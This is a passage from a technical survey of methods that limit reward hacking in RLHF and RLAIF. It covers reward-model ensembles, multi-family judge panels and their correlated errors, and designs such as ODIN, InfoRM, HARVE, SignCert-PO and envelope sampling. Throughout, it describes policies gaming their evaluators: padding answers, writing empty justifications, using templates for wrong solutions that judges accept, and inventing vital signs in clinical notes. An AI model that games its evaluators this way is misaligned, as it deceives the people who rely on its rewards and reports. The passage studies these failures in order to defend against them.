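In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the gold score never declined when answers were selected using the ensemble's minimum reward or a variance penalty, whether the labels were clean or noisy. Using the mean also avoided a decline with clean labels, but not with noisy ones. The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 70% over a single reward model, while the body reports about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones.

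These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. The win rates look more modest. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter reward models, the gold model scored the ensembles' selections higher than a single model's about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, about as large as the policy, the variance penalty raised this to 74%.

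Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01, which didn't noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which did reduce performance. The combination of ensemble and small penalty still prevented overoptimization when the researchers extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000.

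Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models' scores diverged during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold under the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. This fits the intended mechanism, in which the penalty lowered the reward for answers that some models scored too highly, while the mean let the policy move towards them.

A few printed samples show how ensembles affected the policy's writing. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model correctly named Seattle-Tacoma, then kept repeating that it was a major hub and a popular destination. The policies trained on ensembles gave shorter, much less repetitive answers, but these contained confident errors. For example, the policy trained with the variance penalty placed Seattle-Tacoma about 70 miles east of the city, although it lies just to the south.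 Asked for an analogy for cloud computing, the same policy still repeated itself, writing four times that users could access data "quickly and easily".

### Shared errors with human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human preferences for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. For a third task, writing summaries consistent with a news article, they used a public dataset that labels whether one text follows from another.

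They also made their ensembles more diverse by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch, differing only in random seed, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave them two kinds of ensemble. The five reward models in a finetune ensemble share a pretrained network, as in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, while those in a pretrain ensemble each have their own.

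Pretrain ensembles did better than finetune ensembles and single reward models. When 3-billion-parameter reward models picked the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 90.0% with a pretrain ensemble. A larger reward model trained on the same human preferences judged these comparisons.

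The differences between them were clearer after reinforcement learning. The next table gives that larger model's scores for assistant policies trained with the smallest reward models, using the mean to combine scores.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

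With a single reward model, the policy's quality was already declining when the penalty fell to 0.05. With the pretrain ensemble, quality peaked at 0.05 and declined at 0.025. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the pretrain ensemble's score kept rising as the penalty was reduced to the lowest value tested.

Conservative rules had no consistent advantage in these experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation from the mean, instead of the variance. With a penalty of 0.025, this raised the finetune ensemble's score in the table from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretrain ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64. Across best-of-n tests, the plain mean usually scored highest or close to it.

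The researchers then looked for behaviors that the ensembles had failed to prevent. About 8% of the assistant replies in the human preference data were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred replies than among rejected ones. After training with a pretrain ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contradict the article.

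Every model in each ensemble rewarded these changes, so no rule for combining the scores could have detected them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for answers far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same direction.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

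The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the gold model defined quality, so any bias it had counted as quality. If it scored long answers higher, an ensemble that rewarded length would have been correct. The only possible errors were those the smaller models made while learning the gold model's preferences, and these errors can differ between models trained with different random seeds.

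Reward models trained on human labels can also all learn to score length instead of quality. Eisenstein and colleagues could detect this because they measured length, copying and lists directly. Their larger reward model was less reliable for detecting it, since it had learned from the same preferences as the ensemble. Comparing the answers with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those preferences, revealed more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

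The studies also differ in how closely the reward models' training data resembled the starting policy's outputs. Coste and colleagues collected their training pairs from the starting policy. The assistant replies in the human data came from a different, much larger model, so the reward models scored unfamiliar text from the first step. Neither paper separates the effect of this difference from the effect of the labels.

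Greater diversity can't explain Coste and colleagues' more optimistic result, because they used finetune ensembles, the weaker kind. Their findings are also less optimistic than the abstract suggests, since averaging the reward models' scores failed with noisy preference labels and PPO still needed a KL penalty.

RLAIF combines features of both settings. The labels come from a model, as in Coste and colleagues' work, but the developer wants good answers, not just answers the labelling model would rate highly. An ensemble trained on one labeller's labels can correct mistakes made in learning those labels, but it will inherit the labeller's biases.

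### Shared error, private error and noise

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the limit of ensembles into a formula. They write each critic's error on an answer as c + u, where c is an error that all the critics share and u is the critic's own. If the parts are independent and the ensemble has J critics, then

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

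expected disagreement = ((J − 1) / J) × Var(u).

With Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 4, a single critic has an error variance of 5. Averaging five critics lowers it to 1.8, and averaging fifty lowers it to 1.08, but adding more critics can't bring it below 1. The expected disagreement among five critics is 3.2, and it would still be 3.2 if the shared variance, Var(c), rose from 1 to 10.

They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. An excellent answer and a bad answer that every model overrates can both get scores of 9, 8 and 9 from three models. To tell them apart, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a known correct answer.

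Sampling one judge repeatedly helps even less than using an ensemble. Suppose a judge overrates flattering answers by 2 points and its scores also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 16 samples cuts the random part to 0.25, but flattering answers still get 2 extra points, now more predictably. In the formula's terms, every sample has the same c and the same u, so only noise averages out. Zhao and colleagues got mixed results on empty answers with majority votes over five samples, and in an experiment on training opposing critics, a policy still hacked a judge that cast eight votes. Asking one critic several questions, as Gallego did, can reduce the effect of quirks in a question's wording, but the critic's own blind spots remain.

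Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles of critics on grade-school mathematics. The critics chose among 32 answers from a small model that solved only 3% of the problems. An ensemble of five critics picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single critic (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging the critics' scores picked a correct answer on 10.0% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Other ways of combining the scores (the minimum, an uncertainty penalty and two more elaborate rules) achieved between 9.2% and 10.8%, too close to the mean's result to distinguish. The ensemble reduced the inflation of the chosen answer's score more than it improved the answer. The test was small and covered only selection, not training.

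### Cheaper ensembles and averaged weights

An ensemble of five reward models takes roughly five times as much computation as a single model to score each of the policy's answers. A pretrain ensemble also needs five pretraining runs, which few developers can afford for large models.

*UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on merging several expert networks into one reward model, describes ensemble designs that need fewer computing resources. In one, the members share a single network and each has only its own final scoring layer. In another, each member has its own LoRA adapters, a small set of additional trained weights. In the comparison that *UMM-RM* cites, ensembles with adapters resisted reward hacking better than those with separate scoring layers. This may be because the scoring layers all use the same internal features, so if those features don't capture that an answer is empty, none of the layers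 can take it into account.

A developer can also train several reward models under different conditions and merge them into one by averaging each parameter across them, an approach known as WARM. Grading an answer then takes no more compute than with a single reward model, and according to *UMM-RM*, the averaged model is more reliable on unfamiliar answers. But it returns only one score, so the developer can no longer take the minimum or variance of several scores, or treat disagreement between models as a warning.

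Eisenstein and colleagues point out that researchers had tried adapters and weight averaging only with ensembles whose members share a pretrained network. These methods therefore make the less diverse kind of ensemble more efficient, but they don't provide the differences in pretraining that helped most in Google's experiments.

### Panels of judges from different families

Developers can get such differences without pretraining anything by using judges from several companies. PoLL, an early panel of this kind, combined smaller models from different families and outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Later studies measured how independent such judges are.

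Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The reference answer to each was the majority view of 100 people. To measure independence, Kohli recorded where each judge was wrong and calculated the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors. The effective number of votes in a panel of k judges is then

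k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation ρ of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. As the number of judges k grows, this value approaches 1/ρ, so even unlimited similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions overall, compared with about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap on any dataset.

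The best single judge scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Panels can still be useful, because the average judge scored only about 67.5% and a developer without labelled data doesn't know in advance which judge is best.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) extended the measurement to the newest models, using pairs of answers from the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

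| Panel | Average judge's accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight judges | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier and 5 open-weight judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges came from three different companies, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had also found that accurate models share more of their mistakes, and that errors correlate more between models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found almost no same-developer effect among frontier judges, whose errors correlated at 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The two studies use different measures, so their results may not conflict.

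Frontier judges shared few errors with open-weight judges (0.07), so the mixed panel had the highest number of effective votes. It was still slightly less accurate than the three strongest judges, because the open-weight judges were wrong about a third of the time. On a second dataset, on answer safety, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0%. When Hossain and colleagues added a second copy of a fine-tuned judge that differed only in its training seed, the panel gained only 0.11 effective votes.

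These figures all come from fixed test items, but a policy's mistakes during training aren't a random sample. Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so the policy may converge on one of the few errors the judges share, even if their average correlation is low. Zhou's panel of judges from three model families accepted more wrong answers after training, although its votes weren't used in the reward.

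Average correlation can also fall while majority decisions get worse, which Hossain and colleagues show can happen when errors concentrate in a small group of judges. Something similar may have happened during the training runs at Google, where the reward models' rankings diverged even as all of them rewarded lists and longer summaries. In those runs, Eisenstein and colleagues tracked the correlation between the models' scores, not between their errors. To measure error correlation, a developer would need to compare each judge's verdicts with known answers at every checkpoint and count how often the judges are wrong on the same cases.

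### Training against four judges at once

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, directly against a panel of evaluators. The policy solved grade-school mathematics problems, and its reward came from asking the evaluators whether each answer was correct without showing them the reference answer.

When the policy served as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had started to repeat its final answer and write empty justifications, for example that "the only logical conclusion" was that the answer was correct.

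Rentschler and Roberts then added frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families and averaged the four evaluators' log probabilities of "Yes". The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy found templates for wrong solutions that most of the evaluators accepted. The researchers didn't calculate the correlation between the evaluators' errors, but the collapse shows that most of the evaluators shared at least one exploitable weakness.

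The failure is more informative because averaging log probabilities is already a fairly conservative rule. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. A single firm objection would therefore have greatly reduced the policy's reward. However, one of the four evaluators was the policy itself, so its verdicts could change during training, and the result might differ with four frozen judges.

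Giving the evaluator the correct answer on a small share of prompts worked better than using the three extra evaluators. With correct answers on 10% of prompts, accuracy stayed stable through extended training, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that known answers on 1% of prompts can matter so much because they anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. The scale of the reward may also contribute. When an exploit works, the evaluator might give two answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, a difference of 0.1 in log probability. When the evaluator has the correct answer, it might give 0.99 to a right answer and 0.001 to a wrong one, a difference of 6.9. Unlike standard GRPO, the training method used here doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so a prompt with a known answer could discourage an exploit about 70 times as strongly as an ordinary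 prompt encourages it. Standard GRPO would largely remove this extra weight, and known answers on 1% of prompts might then not be enough.

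## Changing the reward model and the use of its score

An ensemble needs several reward models, but other designs need only one. Some change what the reward model responds to, so that length or a known trick no longer raises the score. Others keep the reward model the same and change how the policy learns from the score. Researchers developed most of these designs for RLHF, but the designs work the same way when a language model writes the labels.

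### Separating length from quality

People often prefer longer answers, so reward models learn to score length, and policies learn to pad. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained a reward model that scores length and quality separately. An ordinary reward model ends in a linear layer, called a head, that turns the model's internal features into one score. ODIN has two heads and works as follows:

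1. The model adds the two heads' scores and learns to predict human preferences from the sum.
2. An extra loss, |ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length), pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers.
3. A further loss keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they draw on different features.
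4. The developer discards the length head before reinforcement learning and uses the quality score alone as the reward.

The length head explains the preferences that depend on length, so the quality head has less reason to learn them.

The researchers used 22,065 human comparisons and Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But some bias remained. When the better answer was shorter, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still worse than guessing. This may be because the loss measures correlation across answers to many prompts, and a score can be uncorrelated with length overall but still favor the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

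Policies trained with ODIN improved on measures outside the reward. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the starting policy's, and plotted the results against average length because GPT-4 also tends to favor long answers. At every average length from 210 tokens up, the best ODIN policies did better than the best policies trained with an ordinary reward model, even when those also used reward clipping and a length penalty. Eight college students compared answers of similar length and also preferred ODIN's.

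A length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each token, helped less than ODIN. A stronger KL penalty limited the growth in length but lowered the ratings GPT-4 gave the responses. Chen and colleagues tested ODIN only on length, which a program can count. To separate out flattery in the same way, a developer would need a reliable measure of it.

### Compressing away irrelevant features

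Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to remove irrelevant features without naming them. Their reward model first compresses each answer into a short list of numbers and then computes the score from that list. The model has to pay for the information it keeps:

1. For each number in the list, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, then draws the number at random from that normal distribution.
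2. A small network turns the numbers into a score.
3. Training maximizes log σ(r₁ − r₂) − β(KL₁ + KL₂). Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and β sets the price of information.

Each KL term measures how far the model's distributions are from a standard normal distribution, which carries no information about the answer. A number with mean μ and standard deviation s contributes ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²). This is zero if the model ignores the answer and always outputs μ = 0 and s = 1, and about 2.3 nats if it outputs μ = 2 and s = 0.5. Training therefore favors dropping any feature that does little to predict the labels. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the same objective.

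Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM on both kinds of label. The first test followed the design of Coste and colleagues and used clean and noisy versions of a gold model's labels. When a policy was trained with PPO against an ordinary reward model, its gold score eventually fell, especially with the noisy labels. With InfoRM, the gold score kept rising for both versions.

The second test used human labels, with GPT-4 as an outside judge. On prompts that ask for help, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy in 54.5% of comparisons and a policy trained with an ordinary reward model in 12.0%, with ties in the rest. InfoRM's lead narrowed to 49.0% against 19.5% when the ordinary model had a KL penalty, and to 43.1% against 23.8% when an ensemble replaced the ordinary model. A policy trained with an ensemble of InfoRM models beat one trained with an ordinary ensemble by 48.7% to 15.6%, so the two defences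 work well together.

InfoRM's compression keeps features that predict the labels, whether or not they are good reasons for a preference. If the labeller consistently favors long answers, length predicts the labels, and the model will keep it despite the compression penalty. InfoRM is therefore better suited to removing accidental patterns and noise than to removing a labeller's biases, which are a major concern in RLAIF.

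The compressed list can also help detect reward hacking. Miao and colleagues found that answers GPT-4 identified as hacked, such as repetitive or overcautious ones, tended to have compressed lists far from those of the starting policy's answers. Their index sorts the policy's answers into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest answer from the starting policy, multiplies that distance by the number of answers in the cluster, and adds up the results. If 80 answers form a cluster at a distance of 0.5 and 20 form another at a distance of 6, the index is 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 6 = 160. In one training run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The index has to be computed with an InfoRM model, because outliers in ordinary reward models were only weakly related to hacking.

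### Editing the final layer against known hacks

A developer who has examples of a hack can edit an existing reward model without retraining it. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, first built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a hacked one. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, lawyers helped write the good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to add a single flaw while keeping its length and structure. When the rewrite removed the caveats, a 3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original in only 21% of pairs.

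The score in these models is w · h, where h is the list of features for an answer and w is the head's list of weights. HARVE changes only w:

1. For each kind of hack, take about 20 pairs and keep those in which the reward model scores the hacked answer higher.
2. Subtract the good answer's features from the hacked answer's and average the differences. The result is a direction in feature space that represents the hack.
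3. Combine the directions for the three or four kinds of hack that the model handles worst.
4. Replace w with w − αPw, where Pw is the part of w that lies along those directions and α is the strength of the edit.

In a made-up example with two features, the weights are w = (2, 1) and the hack's direction is (1, 0). A hacked answer with features (3, 1) scores 7, and a good answer with features (1, 3) scores 5. With α = 1, the weights become (0, 1), so the hacked answer scores 1 and the good answer scores 3. With α = 1.25, the weights become (−0.5, 1), so the hack's feature lowers the score instead of having no effect.

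The paper's text reports that, across eight reward models, the share of targeted pairs in which the model preferred the good answer rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points. The detailed results imply a larger gain, from 62.3% to 86.2%. Fine-tuning on the same examples reached about 70%. The text also says that scores on the other kinds of hack rose for all eight models, but in the detailed results they fell for three, by 0.4 to 1.9 points.

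These are static tests of the reward model, and Liu, Bo and colleagues did not train a policy against an edited one. They chose an α above 1 for every model, and as high as 2.5 for one, so each edited model rewards movement away from the hack. If the hack was removing caveats, a policy trained against that model might learn to add needless ones.

### Subtracting the score of baseline answers

Some prompts get high scores almost regardless of the answer. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, correct for this by comparing each new answer with answers from the starting policy. Before reinforcement learning, the starting policy writes several answers to every training prompt, and the reward model scores them. The reward for a new answer y to prompt x is then

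r(x, y) − b(x),

where b(x) is the mean score of the baseline answers to that prompt. If the baseline answers score 6, 7 and 8, a new answer that scores 7.5 gets a reward of 0.5. On another prompt with baseline scores of −1, 0 and 1, a new answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2, although its raw score is much lower.

The researchers trained Llama 7B with PPO and reward models based on human preferences. They compared the contrastive policy with one trained by ordinary PPO on four test sets. GPT-4 judged the outputs in pairs, and three people judged the pairs it left undecided. Quality improved on these measures, which were separate from the reward: the contrastive policy's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 6 to 28 percentage points, or by 7 to 27 points when only GPT-4's verdicts were counted.

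Shen and colleagues also argue that the subtraction reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. They analyze a simple case with rewards of 0 or 1. Let c₀ be the chance that the model accepts a bad answer and c₁ the chance that it rejects a good one. If a new answer is good with probability p and a baseline answer with probability q, the expected difference between their rewards is

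(1 − c₀ − c₁)(p − q).

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, the difference is 0.20 under a perfect reward model but 0.12 when c₀ = 0.3 and c₁ = 0.1. Errors shrink differences in the expected raw reward by the same factor, since that reward is c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁)p. Subtracting a baseline only removes a constant for each prompt, so it does not change how much errors weaken the signal. The formula also gives every bad answer to a prompt the same chance of acceptance, whereas a hack is a bad answer that the reward model accepts unusually often.

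The gain more likely comes from lower noise, which Shen and colleagues also list as a benefit. In PPO, the value model has to learn how high the scores for each prompt usually are, and subtracting the baseline leaves it less to learn. In theory, the subtraction doesn't change the average update, because lowering the reward of every possible answer to a prompt by the same amount favors none of them.

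### Why the subtraction cancels under GRPO

GRPO already compares each answer with others to the same prompt. Suppose the K answers in a group have scores r₁ to r_K with mean m. After subtracting the baseline b, answer i has a reward of rᵢ − b, and the group's mean is m − b. The difference between them is

(rᵢ − b) − (m − b) = rᵢ − m.

The baseline cancels out. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the standard deviation either, so the advantage stays the same. For example, scores of 7, 5, 5 and 3 have a mean of 5 and differ from it by 2, 0, 0 and −2. Subtracting a baseline of 4 gives 3, 1, 1 and −1, which have a mean of 1 and the same differences from it.

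A developer who adds contrastive rewards to GRPO therefore has to generate and score the baseline answers, but training is the same as it would be without them. Subtracting the baseline score has an effect only if another step, such as capping the reward or applying a nonlinear function to it, comes between the subtraction and GRPO's centering of the scores.

### Bounding the reward

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) bends the reward with such a curve. It subtracts the score of a reference answer and applies the sigmoid function σ, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. With M reference answers, the reward is the average

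(1/M) · [σ(r − r₁) + … + σ(r − r_M)],

where r is the new answer's score and r₁ to r_M are the scores of the reference answers. Each term is the reward model's own probability that the new answer is better than that reference answer.

The curve is steepest where the new answer and the reference score the same. With a single reference answer, a lead of 3 points raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.95. Another 3 points add only about a tenth as much, bringing the reward to 0.998. Training therefore rewards the policy strongly for outscoring the reference but adds little for the extreme scores that often come from the reward model's errors. With one reference, the curve keeps answers in the same order, so a hack still earns the higher reward if the reward model scores it higher.

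Standard GRPO can undo the effect of bounding the reward. If half of a group scores 3 points above the reference and the other half scores 6 points above it, the shaped rewards are 0.953 and 0.998. GRPO divides the small differences from the mean by an equally small standard deviation, which gives advantages of −1 and +1, the same as for the raw scores. Dr.GRPO, a variant that omits this division, would give about −0.02 and +0.02, so the bound would work as intended.

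Chen and colleagues tested a cruder bound by clipping the reward to lie between −c and c. In experiments with human labels and PPO, a well-chosen c raised the ratings GPT-4 gave to answers about as long as the starting policy's. Too small a value, such as c = 1, could prevent the policy from learning, and they found no simple rule for choosing c.

### Advantages that could easily change sign

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the reward model would have to change to flip the advantage's sign, and trust the advantage less if a small change is enough.

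They use Dr.GRPO, where the advantage of answer j is its score minus the group's mean. The score is again w · h plus a constant, so the advantage is A = w · (h_j − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average feature list. Changing the weights by a vector of length ε can change A by at most ε times the length of h_j − h̄. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

Δ = |A| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of +1, but the first lies 2 units from the group's average features and the second lies 10, so their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first advantage falls to +0.6 and the second to −1, so training makes the second answer less likely. An answer with unusual features must therefore beat the group's average score by more to keep a positive advantage.

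In each batch, the researchers set ε so that a chosen share of the answers have their advantages reversed. That share was 40% in the main runs with the smallest policy.

The labels came from a gold model, not from people. The next table shows how often the gold model scored a policy's answer above one written by a person. BSPO changes how the reward model is trained, and AdvPO estimates uncertainty from the reward model's training data.

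| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Assistant replies, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Assistant replies, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble with a variance penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

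Ordinary training made the assistant policies worse than before training. SignCert-PO improved them, though the gain for the 3-billion-parameter policy was within the variation between runs. On summaries with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, SignCert-PO did no better than ordinary training, and BSPO did much better than both. SignCert-PO added almost no time to each training step.

Ono and colleagues also compared SignCert-PO with stopping Dr.GRPO early. On summaries with Pythia 1B, the gold reward under Dr.GRPO peaked and then fell, and even the peak was lower than SignCert-PO's final result. But SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. With a very weak one (0.001), the gold reward collapsed under both methods.

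The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers used the gold model's scores to choose every method's settings, which a developer without a gold standard couldn't do. The gold model also supplied the training labels, as it did in the experiments by Coste and colleagues.

The method can also miss hacks. If the reward model scores a hack far above the other answers, |A| is large. Δ is then also large, unless the hack's features are equally unusual, and the method treats the hack as reliable.

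### Choosing which answers to have experts label

A developer can also pay for a few trustworthy labels and use them to correct the judge before training. The usual practice is to label answers from the current policy, but a rare hack may not appear among them, as the exposure experiments showed. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, choose the answers differently, in a method called envelope sampling:

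1. Train a copy of the policy against the uncorrected judge, so that it learns to exploit the judge's errors.
2. Sample answers from this copy, and keep rarer answers with a higher probability than common ones.
3. Have experts label the answers that remain, and correct the judge, for instance by rewriting its rubric.
4. Go back to the original policy and train it against the corrected judge.

The reason for step 2 is that nobody knows which answers the corrected judge will favor. The researchers assume that both the true reward and the corrected judge are close to the original judge. For each answer, they then calculate the highest probability that any policy trained on such a reward could give it. If the copy gives an answer probability p, that upper limit is

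p / (p + (1 − p) · exp(−kσ)), with σ = min(M / √(p(1 − p)), S).

M and S restrict how far the rewards may differ from the original judge's, and k is the reciprocal of the KL penalty's strength. The method samples each answer in proportion to its limit. Suppose only two answers are possible, the copy gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and kσ = 2 for both. Their limits are 0.985 and 0.451, so the method samples them 69% and 31% of the time.

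The researchers also prove that the loss from training on the corrected judge r instead of the true reward h is at most

(k/2) · C · Var(h − r).

The variance measures the judge's remaining error on the labelled distribution. C is the largest ratio of the probability that a possible trained policy gives an answer to the probability that the answer is sampled for labelling. If a trained policy might write a hack 30% of the time but that hack is sampled for labelling only 0.1% of the time, C is at least 300. Envelope sampling makes the worst-case C as small as possible.

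In the first experiment, a judge rewarded a model for agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a trivia question. The untrained model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimizing it against this judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct. Correcting it with 256 envelope samples instead lowered the error rate to 2.1%. The known answers served as the gold standard, and the researchers calculated the effect of training with a formula instead of training the model.

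The second experiment actually trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete documentation, so the policy could raise its score by inventing vital signs such as blood pressure. GPT-5.6 Terra rated eight notes in place of physicians, and another model used the ratings to rewrite the judge's rubric.

| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality rating from GPT-5.6 Terra |
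|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The judge's completeness score rose for both trained policies, so the reward alone would not have shown which one had started to invent findings. Envelope sampling prevented the damage but hardly improved the notes. GPT-5.6 Terra also supplied the eight ratings, so it wasn't an independent gold standard. The policy learned from fixed pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which gives it less chance to search for new errors than GRPO does.

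Experts could also label the copy's answers without favoring the rare ones. The researchers found that this works less well when the judge overrates several kinds of bad answer by different amounts. The copy then mostly writes the kind with the highest score, and the experts see too few examples of the others.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A developer can also get better judgments during training by using a stronger judge only where it is needed. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model that needs little compute to compare pairs of answers and estimate the uncertainty of each comparison. Pairs above a set level of uncertainty go to a large reasoning judge. On static benchmarks, this was significantly more accurate than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge, and the researchers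 report that it also improved the policies they trained.

The cost depends on the share of pairs that go to the judge. If the judge costs 20 times as much per pair as the reward model, sending it 10% of the pairs triples the cost, since 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3. Judging every pair would cost 20 times as much.

Suppose the reward model is wrong on 20 of 100 pairs, and 8 of those errors are among the 20 pairs it is least certain about. A perfect judge that checks those 20 pairs reduces the errors to 12, compared with an average of 16 if it checks 20 random pairs. The reward model is confident about the 12 that remain, so the policy can exploit them without the judge checking them.

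*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise argues that a judge that uses few resources must estimate its own uncertainty accurately, and notes that general-purpose language models do this unreliably. Training a judge on suitable data with a suitable loss can make its probabilities accurate, but reinforcement learning then moves the policy's answers away from that data.

### What each design takes for granted

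ODIN and HARVE require developers to identify the bias in advance, so neither offers much protection against a hack that nobody has noticed yet. ODIN needs a way to measure the bias on every answer, while HARVE needs only a few dozen examples. InfoRM doesn't need a named bias, but it relies on the labels being accurate, because it keeps whatever predicts them.

SignCert-PO and deferral to a stronger judge can also be used without knowing what the bias is. Both rely on the reward model showing signs of uncertainty when it is wrong, such as a fragile advantage or a low-confidence comparison. The ensemble experiments showed how this can fail, because all the models agreed in rewarding lists and longer summaries.

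Contrastive rewards and bounded rewards depend on reference answers, which usually come from the starting policy. If those answers are poor, an answer that exploits the reward model can outscore them more easily. The KL penalty also relies on the starting policy, but staying close to that policy doesn't guarantee that reward hacking is avoided. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that DPO and several related methods can lead to reward hacking even when the policy has moved only slightly. In their example, the training data contains many comparisons involving a good answer and only one involving a bad answer. That one comparison happens to favor the bad answer, so the policy learns to give it too much weight. The proof covers simple problems with three possible answers and training on fixed preferences, not PPO or GRPO.

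The hardest case for these designs is a bias that nobody has named, that the critic is confident about, and that the starting policy rarely triggers. Only envelope sampling is built to find such a bias, because it first lets a copy of the policy search for the hack. It still needs labels from someone who can recognize the hack, and it assumes that the judge was nearly right initially. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a developer usually can't verify this assumption.

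## Training an opposing critic

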